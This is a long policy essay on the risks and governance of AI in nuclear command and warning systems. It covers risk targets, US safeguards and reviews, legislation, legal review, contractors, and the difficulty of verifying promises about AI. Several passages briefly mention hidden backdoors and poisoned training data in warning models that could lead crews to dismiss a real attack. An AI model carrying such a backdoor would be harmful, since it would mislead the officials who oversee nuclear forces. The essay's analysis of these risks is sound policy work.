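In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose judging the whole nuclear command system by a single result, the yearly probability of an accidental launch. They take the idea from civil nuclear regulation. American regulators used to prescribe safety features without calculating how likely each accident was. A 1975 study of reactor safety introduced event trees, which follow an initial fault through every later success or failure and multiply the probabilities along the way. Regulators developed the method further after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and by 1986 they had set a goal that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

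Rules of this kind specify a result but not how to achieve it. The regulator gives the example of a rule requiring a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet, whether by rip-cord or automatically. Saltini and Pan think this approach suits AI, because the technology changes quickly and nuclear-armed states will use it in different ways. They suggest that states agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million a year.

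The imaginary classifier can start an event tree, again with illustrative numbers. It raises a false alarm once in ten years. The independent radar wrongly confirms one in 100 of these alarms, the crew fails to catch one in 100 of the confirmed alarms, and leaders order a launch in one in 100 of the cases that reach them. Multiplying these rates gives one accidental launch in 10 million years, which is the proposed limit.

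If a shared model causes a tenth of the false alarms, the risk rises to about eleven times the limit. If automation bias leads the crew to accept half of the confirmed alarms instead of one in 100, it rises to fifty times the limit. An event tree lets a designer make these comparisons and see which safeguard is worth the most money. It also shows why Saltini and Pan consider the promise of a human in the loop insufficient, since the human is one branch of the tree and may be unreliable.

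The total is much less trustworthy than the comparisons. Reactor engineers can count pump and valve failures at many plants, but nobody has data on how often leaders order a launch after a crew mistakenly confirms a false alarm. The branches are also unlikely to be independent, because a leader will more readily believe a warning that the crew has confirmed. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organizational failures poorly. For that reason, civil regulators kept some fixed requirements and the principle of defence in depth, which calls for layers of protection that are very unlikely to fail together.

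They criticize promises of human control for creating a false sense of security, and an official figure of one in 10 million could do the same. They reply that the attempt would be worthwhile even if it failed, because governments might discover that they can't calculate the risk with any confidence, or that the lowest achievable risk is still too high. This is a good argument for each nuclear-armed state to do its own analysis, but a weaker one for an agreed number, at least until somebody shows that two independent teams would get roughly the same answer for the same system.

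### Where AI could make nuclear forces safer

The same arithmetic supports the case for AI. A classifier that made a tenth as many mistakes would raise a false alarm once a century instead of once a decade. The Federation of American Scientists memo argues that AI in warning systems could give leaders more time. Lin adds that it could resolve conflicting signals faster, though he thinks it could also produce more false indications in some circumstances. These are expectations, and none of these sources reports a trial in which AI reduced false alarms in a nuclear warning system.

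The benefits are easier to believe for tasks further from the launch decision. Lin suggests using AI to help screen the people who handle nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's reliability programme already evaluates them continuously for problems such as debt, drug use or security violations, and software could flag cases for a human to review. AI could also check identities at the entrance to a weapons site, for instance by how a person walks. A mistake in either system might harm someone's career or hold up a guard, but people would have time to correct it.

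This is one of six conditions under which Lin considers a nuclear use of AI less risky:

- mistakes have minor consequences
- a similar commercial product exists
- people have time to review the output
- they can check the output against known facts
- the rest of the system works without the AI
- some independent mechanism can prevent the worst results of a failure

Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions. The warning classifier fails the first and probably the third. It meets the fourth only for harmless events, since it has no real attacks to learn from. Whether it meets the last two depends on how engineers build it. Lin does not combine the conditions into a score, because they measure different things, but a use that meets few of them is a poor place to start using AI.

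Claims about language models call for more caution. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that the US military should use these models to understand how a conflict might escalate. Payne sees similar promise, provided that researchers first establish where the models do and don't reason like humans, because models can play thousands of games that would be far too expensive to run with people. A planner could use such games to find possibilities that nobody had considered, but the instability that Jensen and colleagues measured is a reason not to use the games to estimate how likely those possibilities are.

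The safest role for AI in the warning system itself may be to cast doubt on alarms from the existing sensors, for instance by flagging that the sun is behind the missile fields, without being able to raise an alarm of its own. It could then add no false alarms, though a mistake or a backdoor might lead a crew to dismiss a real attack. A government that relies on submarines can still retaliate after a missed warning, but one that relies on launch on warning would consider such a mistake intolerable and would probably tolerate more false alarms to avoid missing an attack.

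## Accountability, tested on US nuclear safety reviews

Someone has to decide how many false alarms a nuclear warning system may raise, and answer for that choice. For such decisions, the US declaration and the Pathways to Action together cover a responsible human chain of command, senior oversight of high-consequence systems, legal review, training, and reviews after incidents. China's 2021 position paper proposes that every state set up a mechanism to keep humans accountable, as Su and colleagues note.

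These texts leave the details to each government. US nuclear forces have followed much more specific rules for decades, and those rules place strict limits on almost everyone except the president.

### Two people at the launch controls, one at the top

US nuclear command must satisfy what Hays calls the always/never rule. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them without that order. The Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, call the safety, security and control measures that serve this rule "nuclear surety." The Pentagon also lists protection against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized access among the purposes of NC3, in a passage quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

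Codes show a crew that an order is genuine, and the two-person rule stops one crew member from acting without an order. The AI texts contain nothing as strict. Under the US declaration, operators should be well trained, but the two-person rule requires a second officer because even a well-trained officer may be disloyal, ill or mistaken.

The warheads go through a similar review. The heads of the national weapons laboratories assess the stockpile every year, and the U.S. Code requires a team with experts from the other two laboratories to challenge each assessment. The laboratory heads report to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior Pentagon and Energy Department officials, by 1 December. The US declaration lets defence personnel audit an AI system's methods and data, but it does not require a rival team to challenge the developers' work.

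None of this applies to the decision to use the weapons, which the president can make without the agreement of the secretary of defense, the generals on the conference call or Congress.

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) treats nuclear forces as a model for armies in which AI might one day replace most soldiers. He finds that nuclear forces have three kinds of safeguard. The first authenticates orders, so that forces act only on genuine ones. The second limits how much of the force a single compromised person or computer can reach. The third tests whether an order is sound, either by requiring a second person's consent or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. Torges argues that commanders have good reason to adopt authentication and access limits, because both protect their own control. They often resist checks on their orders,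 which usually can't be adopted without their consent.

The United States fits this pattern. Its only real check on the soundness of a president's order is an officer's duty to refuse an illegal one. General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, said in 2017 that he would tell the president if an order was illegal, and that he expected the president to ask what would be legal instead. This check works only among the senior officers who speak to the president. A missile crew receives a coded message that gives no reasons, so it cannot judge whether the order is lawful.

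Defenders of sole authority argue that a second approver might be dead or out of reach during an attack. That argument is strong when missiles are minutes away, but weak when a president has days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first.

The lack of a check on the president matters for AI because codes and two-person rules cannot stop a genuine order based on a faulty machine report. General Cotton promised the Senate in 2025 that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans", but nobody can overrule the president, who has the most authority.

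Congress can at least ask questions in advance. Another provision of the U.S. Code requires the secretary of defense to brief the defence committees by 15 March each year on the strategy, plans and options for nuclear use. Members could use that briefing to ask which AI tools helped shape the options.

### Two fail-safe reviews in thirty years

A fail-safe review looks for weaknesses in the whole nuclear system, from the sensors to the weapons. The United States has held two. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the first in the early 1990s and chose the diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick to lead it. Senator Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, strongly supported the review. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the government later made improvements that Kirkpatrick's committee had identified.

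Nunn also pushed for the second review. By then he had left the Senate and was co-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks. He and his co-chair, former energy secretary Ernest Moniz, began campaigning for a new review in early 2020. Congress required one in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2022, and the Biden administration announced it in the Nuclear Posture Review in October 2022.

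The law required the secretary of defense to set up an independent advisory committee on the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3, and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it. The committee had to look for ways to prevent unauthorized, inadvertent or mistaken use, including use after a false warning. It had no power over the president's authority, but it could ask whether the information reaching the president might be wrong.

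The committee finished its work in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. NTI offers the committee's final report for download, but NTI's summary lists no findings and does not describe what the Pentagon changed. Governments have good reason to keep weaknesses secret, but they could still publish how many recommendations they accepted and how many they have carried out. Those numbers would not help an attacker, and they would let outsiders judge whether a review had any effect.

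The two American fail-safe reviews were about thirty years apart, although NTI describes such reviews as periodic. The same man pressed for both, and the reviews are a fragile safeguard if they depend on one person's persistence.

### The case for a review that covers AI

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, senior director Isabelle Williams called for a new round of reviews. She wants every nuclear-armed state to hold one that covers AI.

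The timing supports her view. The Biden administration announced the last US review a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the committee finished more than a year before the head of STRATCOM called AI integral to the command's mission.

Williams mainly argues that machine learning weakens three assumptions behind earlier reviews. Reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. Hidden backdoors, automation bias and the shortage of real attacks to test on make these assumptions less reliable. Williams adds that builders of the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officials do not understand the models. A committee that included both might notice dangers that either group alone would miss.

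Her claim that AI's role in nuclear operations is "an emerging reality" goes further than the evidence, because the wars she mentions, in Ukraine and Iran, are conventional. The uncertainty about AI's current role is a reason for a review, which could establish where the software is already in use. A government can also hold one without negotiating with anyone.

A more serious objection is that reviews are slow. Companies replace their models within months, so a report on the models in use would be out of date before Congress read it. Reviewers would do better to examine how the Pentagon decides to allow AI into nuclear systems, and leave the assessment of individual models to a permanent body.

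The Nuclear Weapons Council has no member from an office that specializes in AI. The Federation of American Scientists memo on AI risk assessment proposes adding the Pentagon's chief AI office and its advanced research agency, DARPA, either as full members or on a subcommittee. Under the proposal, several agencies, including NNSA and STRATCOM, would write a common framework for assessing AI risks, which STRATCOM and the AI office would then apply. STRATCOM has the operational knowledge for this, but it would help write the rules, apply them and use the systems they cover. An independent review every few years would be a sensible check.

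### What Congress has legislated

Section 1638 of the 2025 defence authorization act, the policy statement on nuclear safeguards, is still the main US law on the subject. Most of the safeguards it names come at the end of the process, and it creates no approval procedure or penalty.

Congress added little in the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* summarizes the act's notable nuclear provisions and includes none on AI. Congress was precise about other nuclear matters in the same act, writing a minimum of 400 deployed land-based missiles into permanent law and requiring progress reports on a new bomber broken down into six-month steps.

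The act does contain rules on AI in general. The important ones, according to the Institute for Law & AI, include a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that Congress put AI in the part of the act on cyberspace. AI policy and nuclear policy are therefore separate even within a single law.

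In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stronger rule as part of a draft of the next authorization act. The rule would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft would also write into law the Pentagon's existing review process for autonomous weapons, require records of how systems select targets, and set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

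Writing the review process into law would matter because the Pentagon can change its own directive at any time. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May that the governance framework "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected the policy to change more often. The committee also wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

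The ban would turn a promise about launch decisions into an enforceable rule. Like the Lima clause, it would not affect software used to warn the president that an attack is under way. The committee also left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting. According to the Arms Control Association, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that ban in a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026).

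Gillibrand's bill would also require senior approval before a "high-consequence" AI application went into operation. An official no lower than an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to determine in writing that it met requirements including realistic testing, legal review, documented limits and failure modes, a fallback procedure, and logs good enough for investigators to use. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before it first used a new category of application, and identify the accountable decision-makers and operators. In extraordinary circumstances, it could notify them up to 48 hours after first use. The US declaration calls for senior oversight of such systems but does not require an official to sign an approval or be named as accountable.

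Even this bill is unclear about warning systems. Its definition of high-consequence AI includes any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications, but the only nuclear uses it requires the secretary to designate are target selection and the launch or detonation of a weapon. A secretary could cite this narrower requirement to avoid putting a missile-warning classifier through the procedure.

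None of these proposals was law in late November 2026. The House had passed an authorization bill that included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, but the Senate had failed to open debate a week earlier (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In the midterm elections, Democrats won control of both chambers from January, which made the bill's future uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026) reported on 28 November that Congress was still negotiating the final version.

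### Legal review of a weapon whose legality is in dispute

Lawyers reviewing a new conventional weapon ask whether armed forces could use it within the law of armed conflict, for instance whether soldiers could aim it at a military target without hitting civilians indiscriminately. A review of an AI targeting tool might lead to a useful restriction, such as a ban on using it in cities.

Lawyers disagree even about whether any use of nuclear weapons could be lawful. The Red Cross considers lawful use "extremely doubtful" because of the catastrophic effects on people. Su and colleagues also cite experts who argue that even a theoretical exception would violate human rights in ways a court could judge.

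Nuclear-armed states reply that lawful use is possible. In the 1990s the United Kingdom gave the International Court of Justice two examples, a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas and one used against troops in a sparsely populated area. American guidance published in 2013 requires nuclear plans to follow the principles of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids excessive civilian harm. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law, but it could not decide whether it would do so in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

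A reviewer who shared the Red Cross's view would have to reject any AI designed to support nuclear use, however well it worked. A reviewer who accepted the British examples would look at the weapon's yield and who was near the target, and a warning classifier affects neither. In both cases the legal conclusion has almost nothing to do with the quality of the AI. Software that picks targets or estimates civilian deaths is an exception, because an error could turn a plan that lawyers had accepted into an unlawful one.

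Lawyers can study a prepared plan for months, but if AI adapted plans during a crisis, as Hays proposes, the president might have to choose among options that no lawyer had seen. Planners could reduce this risk by confining the software to targets and yields that lawyers had already examined, and by marking any new option. Even a plan that passed every legal check could still be used in response to a false alarm.

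### Investigating before a launch

Accountability for nuclear systems has to begin with failures much smaller than a mistaken launch. When a conventional strike hits the wrong building, investigators can find the cause, compensate the victims and correct the procedure. A mistaken nuclear launch might leave no chance to do this, because retaliation could be on its way before anyone knew there had been a mistake, and the people who would run the inquiry might be dead.

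In February 2014, after allegations that Air Force and Navy personnel had cheated on nuclear-related exams, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of US nuclear forces, one internal and one independent, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. An officer who cheats on such an exam may not know the procedures that prevent an accidental launch.

Comparable events involving AI would include conflicting satellite and radar readings, a model that behaves differently after an update, or an intelligence summary that cites an invented source. The repository in the Senate draft would cover near misses like these. It would help with nuclear warning only if the nuclear commands were required to contribute, probably in a classified section, because secrecy gives them a reason not to.

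It would also depend on crews being willing to report. Crews who expected a reprimand like Petrov's would keep quiet about doubtful readings, so the reporting rules would need to protect them.

The duty officer is often the wrong person to blame. If a model shared by both sensors reports a false attack, the officer who believes the screen is less to blame than the official who decided years earlier to do without an independent source. That official may have changed jobs or retired by then, and nobody can hold them to account without a signed approval and the evidence behind it. Investigators need the same documents after a near miss to prevent another.

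### Companies whose models arrive indirectly

The American surety rules date from a time when nuclear forces mostly used equipment that the government had ordered for them. An AI model can now influence these forces even if nobody bought it for that purpose. Su and colleagues expect some nuclear weapons contractors and subcontractors to adopt AI, and want awareness of the risks throughout the supply chain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations and decision support among the routes by which AI can influence nuclear forces.

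An intelligence summary in a nuclear briefing might come from a company's general-purpose language model. If the company updated the model, the new version might leave out more of the doubts in the original reports. The company would not know the summary was used in the briefing, which is secret, and the officers there would not know a model wrote it if the document did not mention AI. A subcontractor that uses an AI coding assistant to write software for a communications router could create a similar problem, with even less evidence of its source.

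Congress has dealt with part of this. Section 1513 of the 2026 act requires a framework of security standards for AI systems, covering supply chains, tampering and data theft, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. These standards protect a model against attackers, but they would not catch the update in the example, which the company made in good faith.

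Gillibrand's bill defines an incident more broadly, including poisoned training data, backdoors, a compromised supply chain and worrying behaviour that the company had not previously disclosed. But it covers only contractors that supply frontier models, meaning large or general-purpose models that the secretary of defense designates as significant for national security. A small firm that trained a specialized missile classifier would probably not be covered, although its product could be much closer to a nuclear decision than a chatbot is.

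Responsibility has to be divided between the company and the government, because a company cannot certify a model for a use it is not allowed to know about, and a government cannot hand responsibility for its nuclear forces to a supplier. The company can reasonably answer for what it knew and disclosed, including the origin of the model's training data, known failures and every change to the model. The official who connects the model to a nuclear system, or accepts its output in a nuclear assessment, should answer for that use.

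Contracts could support this division by specifying the version in use, requiring notice before an update, and applying the same terms to subcontractors. Intelligence agencies would have to label work done with generative AI, as Shanahan proposes, so that nuclear commands know which contracts matter. Some companies will refuse to disclose the sources of their training data. The Pentagon may accept this for an office assistant, but it should not accept it for anything that feeds information into nuclear warning.

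## Transparency, tested on promises that cannot be inspected

If a company tells the Pentagon where a model's training data came from, the Pentagon can judge the model better, but China learns nothing. In their texts on military AI, governments use the word "transparency" for openness inside one government and for openness between rivals. It can mean that:

- operators understand how a system reaches its output
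- a military can audit the data and methods behind its own systems
- a government tells other states what its policy is
- other states can verify that the government keeps to that policy

Operators of a nuclear system have clearance to work on it, so the obstacle to their understanding it is the opacity of machine-learning models rather than secrecy. Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that such a model may show which features of the data go along with its conclusion, but cannot by itself explain why it reached it. A warning crew can still have a list of the model's known failures and a display that traces an alert to the sensor readings. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes that political leaders should, at a minimum, know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and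 have the authority and time to disregard it.

Internal audits can apply to nuclear weapons almost unchanged, because the US declaration already reserves them for a state's own personnel. The auditors would need both security clearance and knowledge of machine learning, and agencies that normally keep their data from each other would have to share it with them. A government can arrange this without other states' agreement.

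Governments can still publish their policies on AI in nuclear weapons, but rivals learn from them only what a government wants others to believe. In its 2022 defence AI strategy, the United Kingdom promised that, whatever AI its strategic systems used, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". Su and colleagues note that when a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in nuclear command in 2025, the Ministry of Defence answered that research on the risks was under way. India's delegate insisted in an October 2026 speech to the UN that nuclear disarmament be verifiable, according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*, but he offered no way to verify that humans would decide on nuclear use.

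### "No machine learning in our attack-assessment software"

Suppose a nuclear-armed state makes this declaration, and a rival wants to know whether it is true. The promise is far more precise than "human control" because it covers only the software that turns sensor data into a judgement that an attack is under way.

The rival could check almost nothing from outside, because satellite images cannot show which software a warning centre runs. A spy might find out, but the rival could not show anyone the evidence without endangering the spy.

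Inspectors inside the building could count the computers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey, cites Mauricio Baker's argument that verifying AI could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods early. That might work for the largest models, which need thousands of specialized chips to train. But a classifier that labels heat sources can be small enough to run on ordinary machines. Even language models take little computing power to adapt once someone else has trained them. Su and colleagues report that in 2024 the Chinese military built an intelligence-analysis tool from a model that the American company Meta had made public.

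Counting chips would also not show what they are used for. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, which can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that distinguish them. Engineers might build chips that enforce limits by themselves, though this could take several years. A state would then have to install a chip that its rival trusted in its own warning system, and its generals would surely suspect that the chip had a hidden switch.

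The remaining way to check such a promise is to read the code, and the state has good reasons to refuse. The code would show which signals the system treats as a missile, how many sensors must agree, and what it misses. An attacker could design a missile to exploit those weaknesses. The software also estimates where warheads will land as part of attack assessment, so its databases may list the sites the state most wants to protect.

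Even inspectors who saw everything could not settle the question. Engineers could train a model on old sensor data, then write out its behaviour as a few thousand if-then rules, and nobody reading the rules could tell whether a person or an algorithm had chosen the numbers in them. The state could also put machine learning into the software that cleans up the satellite images before the assessment starts, which would leave the declaration literally true. Or it could install an update after the inspectors left. Restoring a deleted model takes minutes, whereas replacing destroyed missiles takes months or years.

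Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". He is right about a promise like this one, and vaguer promises are even harder to verify. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace*, which Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders adopted in July 2026, calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. Inspectors would have to find the software and then agree on whether the people who installed it had been reckless.

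States sign treaties that nobody can enforce, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives two examples. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no member has ever done so. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and states have violated it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, attribute this lack of verification to the mix of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research capabilities and the civilian uses of most of the technology. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify. An unverified ban can still strengthen a norm, but few governments would rely on one for the survival of their missiles.

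### What the law lets nuclear-armed states share

A government that wanted to be more open would face legal limits. Under Article I of the NPT, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. The treaty counts India, Israel and Pakistan as non-nuclear-weapon states. Su and colleagues infer that audits of nuclear data must stay inside one country or, at most, a small group of nuclear-weapon states.

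The NPT's wording does not forbid the United States to tell China how it tests warning software, and a description of a test would hardly help anyone build a bomb. National secrecy laws probably prevent more information from being shared than the NPT does. Still, officials tend to read all these rules cautiously. American officials were worried about the safety of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and after 2001 the United States helped Pakistan to guard them. But the New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had decided, on legal grounds, not to share the electronic locks it uses as a safety device on its own weapons.

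The main exception is the Mutual Defence Agreement that the United Kingdom and the United States signed in 1958, ten years before the NPT. It allows them to exchange secret information about nuclear weapons, including their design. The British had already built their own, so the exchange did not create a new nuclear power. The two governments could probably use the agreement to audit the training data behind each other's warning models. But it works because neither expects the other to attack. An audit by China or Russia would reassure far more people, but those are the countries Washington would be least willing to invite.

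Allies can avoid part of the problem by starting with conventional forces. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States are already working on common algorithms for all three militaries under AUKUS, their security partnership. Su and colleagues suggest that such partners could agree on how to evaluate military AI for particular uses, and that nuclear programmes could adopt the same standards later. Australia, which has no nuclear weapons, would then have helped set standards for nuclear software without needing to see it.

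### What warhead inspectors can teach

Disarmament specialists have a similar problem with warheads, because an inspector has to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how to build one. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains that US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties largely avoided the problem by limiting missiles and bombers, which are big enough to count.

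The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Their warheads were arranged differently and so gave off different patterns of neutrons, which let inspectors tell the missiles apart with a radiation detector, without opening anything. Fujimoto and Benz use this case to show that AI lacks a physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept.

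The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States launched in 2014, works on how to follow a warhead through dismantlement. It brings together 30 countries, with and without nuclear weapons, and the European Union. It has studied methods such as the information barrier, a device that measures an object's radiation, compares it with what a warhead should emit and shows inspectors only a green or red light. Seals and cameras then make sure nobody swaps the object for another. Members have practised such procedures in exercises, but no treaty uses them yet.

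Software has a rough equivalent of the seal. The state could calculate a hash of its assessment program and give it to its rival. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code, but nobody can reconstruct the code from it. Inspectors could later recalculate the hash on the working system, and a mismatch would show that the program had changed without revealing the code.

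But a matching hash would not show that the original program was free of machine learning, or that the crews rely on the program the inspectors tested. A camera can follow a warhead because it is a single object, but a state can make any number of copies of a program and run a different program on a screen in the next room.

Cryptographers have a more ambitious tool, the zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without disclosing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that one team needed 803 seconds on an advanced chip to prove a single answer from a language model with 13 billion parameters. That is over 13 minutes, close to the shortest warning of an intercontinental attack, although inspectors could check afterwards. The larger problem is that the invented declaration concerns the absence of a model, while such a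 proof covers only a model the state admits to using and cannot rule out others.

The partnership's way of working might transfer to software, even though the green light doesn't. States without nuclear weapons have helped design its checks without learning anyone's secrets, and have done so long before any treaty requires the checks. Su and colleagues think such initiatives could offer lessons for AI. A similar group could at least find out which narrower promises can be checked, such as a promise that a declared program has not changed since a certain date.

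### Substitutes and how they worked before

Governments that cannot inspect each other can still use confidence-building measures. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) counts the US–China incident channel of 2026 as one and notes that it also lacks verification. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that AI may now offer more room for agreement than other nuclear subjects. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House has only begun to look for specific measures, but most candidates have a nuclear precedent.

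The closest precedent for a declared limit on software is the 1994 promise by the United States and Russia to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other. Crews changed the target data, but nobody could check that they had, and they could restore the old targets within minutes. The leaders of all five recognized nuclear-weapon states repeated the assurance in January 2022, while Russian troops were massing around Ukraine. The promise may have meant that a missile fired by accident would land in the ocean, a useful safeguard, but there is little sign that it made any government trust another more.

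An earlier pair of unverified promises achieved much more. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced, without a treaty, that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. Both sides removed thousands, though the United States later complained that Russia had not finished. Each had its own reason to act, since the Soviet Union was breaking up and neither government wanted Soviet weapons scattered across new countries. A limit on AI would likewise be easiest to believe if the military promising it already distrusted the software.

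Su and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to publish declarations on how they integrate AI, perhaps endorsed by the UN Security Council. An endorsement would make a broken promise more embarrassing but no easier to detect. States would also need to agree on what the declarations' terms mean. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants China and the United States to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they don't use the same phrase for different degrees of autonomy.

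The best precedent for exchanging test methods is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each to compare their ways of estimating its power. The experiment helped resolve disputes about such estimates that had held up a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Engineers could similarly compare ways of testing warning models, such as how to simulate sunlight at awkward angles or check that two sensors fail independently. Su and colleagues also propose exchanging the results of evaluations and simulated attacks on advanced models. For nuclear software, sharing results would reveal too much, because they would list its weaknesses. Sharing only the methods would reveal less, although a rival might still notice which tests were missing. The engineers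 would also have no equivalent of the explosions that the scientists measured together in 1988.

Incident notification has a precedent in a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each agreed to inform the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. When the training tape caused a false alarm in the American system in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to President Jimmy Carter after the story had reached the press, which suggests that the procedure had not worked. A lawyer could argue that it did not apply, since the Americans had detected no object and suffered no interference. An agreement on AI would therefore have to explicitly cover false alarms caused by a state's own software.

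Embarrassment also delays notification. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. It killed no one, yet India took two days to acknowledge the launch publicly. A government would find it even harder to report a fault in its nuclear warning system before fixing it.

Advance notice is easier to give because nobody has to admit a mistake. Washington and Moscow have had an agreement since 1988 to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least a day ahead, and it has lasted even when relations were much worse than when it began. However, a notice may not reach the people who need it. Norway had told Russia about the research rocket that alarmed Russian radar operators in 1995, but the message never reached them. Software could help by checking each detection against a list of announced launches, if someone keeps the list up to date.

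The European Leadership Network proposes extending such notices to exercises with autonomous systems. Its model is the Vienna Document, under which European states, Canada, the United States and others exchange information on conventional forces. It rightly adds that this effort should not seek disclosure of sensitive nuclear systems. But the model has a poor recent record. In February 2022, Ukraine used the document's procedures to ask Russia about its troops on the Ukrainian border, and Russia did not answer.

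Hotlines have the longest record. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours during the Cuban missile crisis. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet leadership why American aircraft were flying towards a US ship that Israel had attacked by mistake. In May 2025 the heads of operations of the Indian and Pakistani armies agreed in a call to stop fighting. Su and colleagues think a hotline for AI incidents could be particularly useful to these two countries.

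A hotline works only if someone answers, and in February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Jiang has proposed a US-China military hotline for AI incidents, but he also warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for people to intervene. During a missile alarm, an attacker would deny having launched anything, just as an innocent government would. The call helps more if the caller can point to something the other side can check with its own sensors.

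A joint data centre is meant to supply that. For a few weeks around New Year 2000, when both countries feared that the date change would confuse their computers, Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado and watched for missile launches on shared screens. The arrangement worked well enough that the two presidents agreed in June 2000 to open a permanent centre in Moscow. Officials argued about taxes and legal liability, and later about missile defence, and the centre never opened. It is the only substitute on the list that two governments agreed to and then failed to build. It would also do the most of any of them against a false alarm by an AI model, because officers could compare the model's report with data it had not processed.

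### Whether secrecy deters

Some strategists would not want more openness even if it were easy. Fujimoto and Benz, citing Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, summarize the objection that a country revealing its military weaknesses may invite an adversary to exploit them, which can itself cause instability. An attacker who knew that a president would always wait for the first detonation might think a surprise attack on the missile silos could succeed. Having to guess would make the plan look much riskier. Such secrecy matters most to a state with a small arsenal, because it can lose fewer weapons before it is unable to retaliate.

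The reply is that a rival who knows nothing will assume the worst. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged them with boasts. Satellite photographs corrected the mistake in 1961 by showing that the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen. By then the United States was already committed to a large missile programme of its own, so the bluff had left the Soviet Union less secure. Satellites cannot correct an exaggerated belief about a rival's software.

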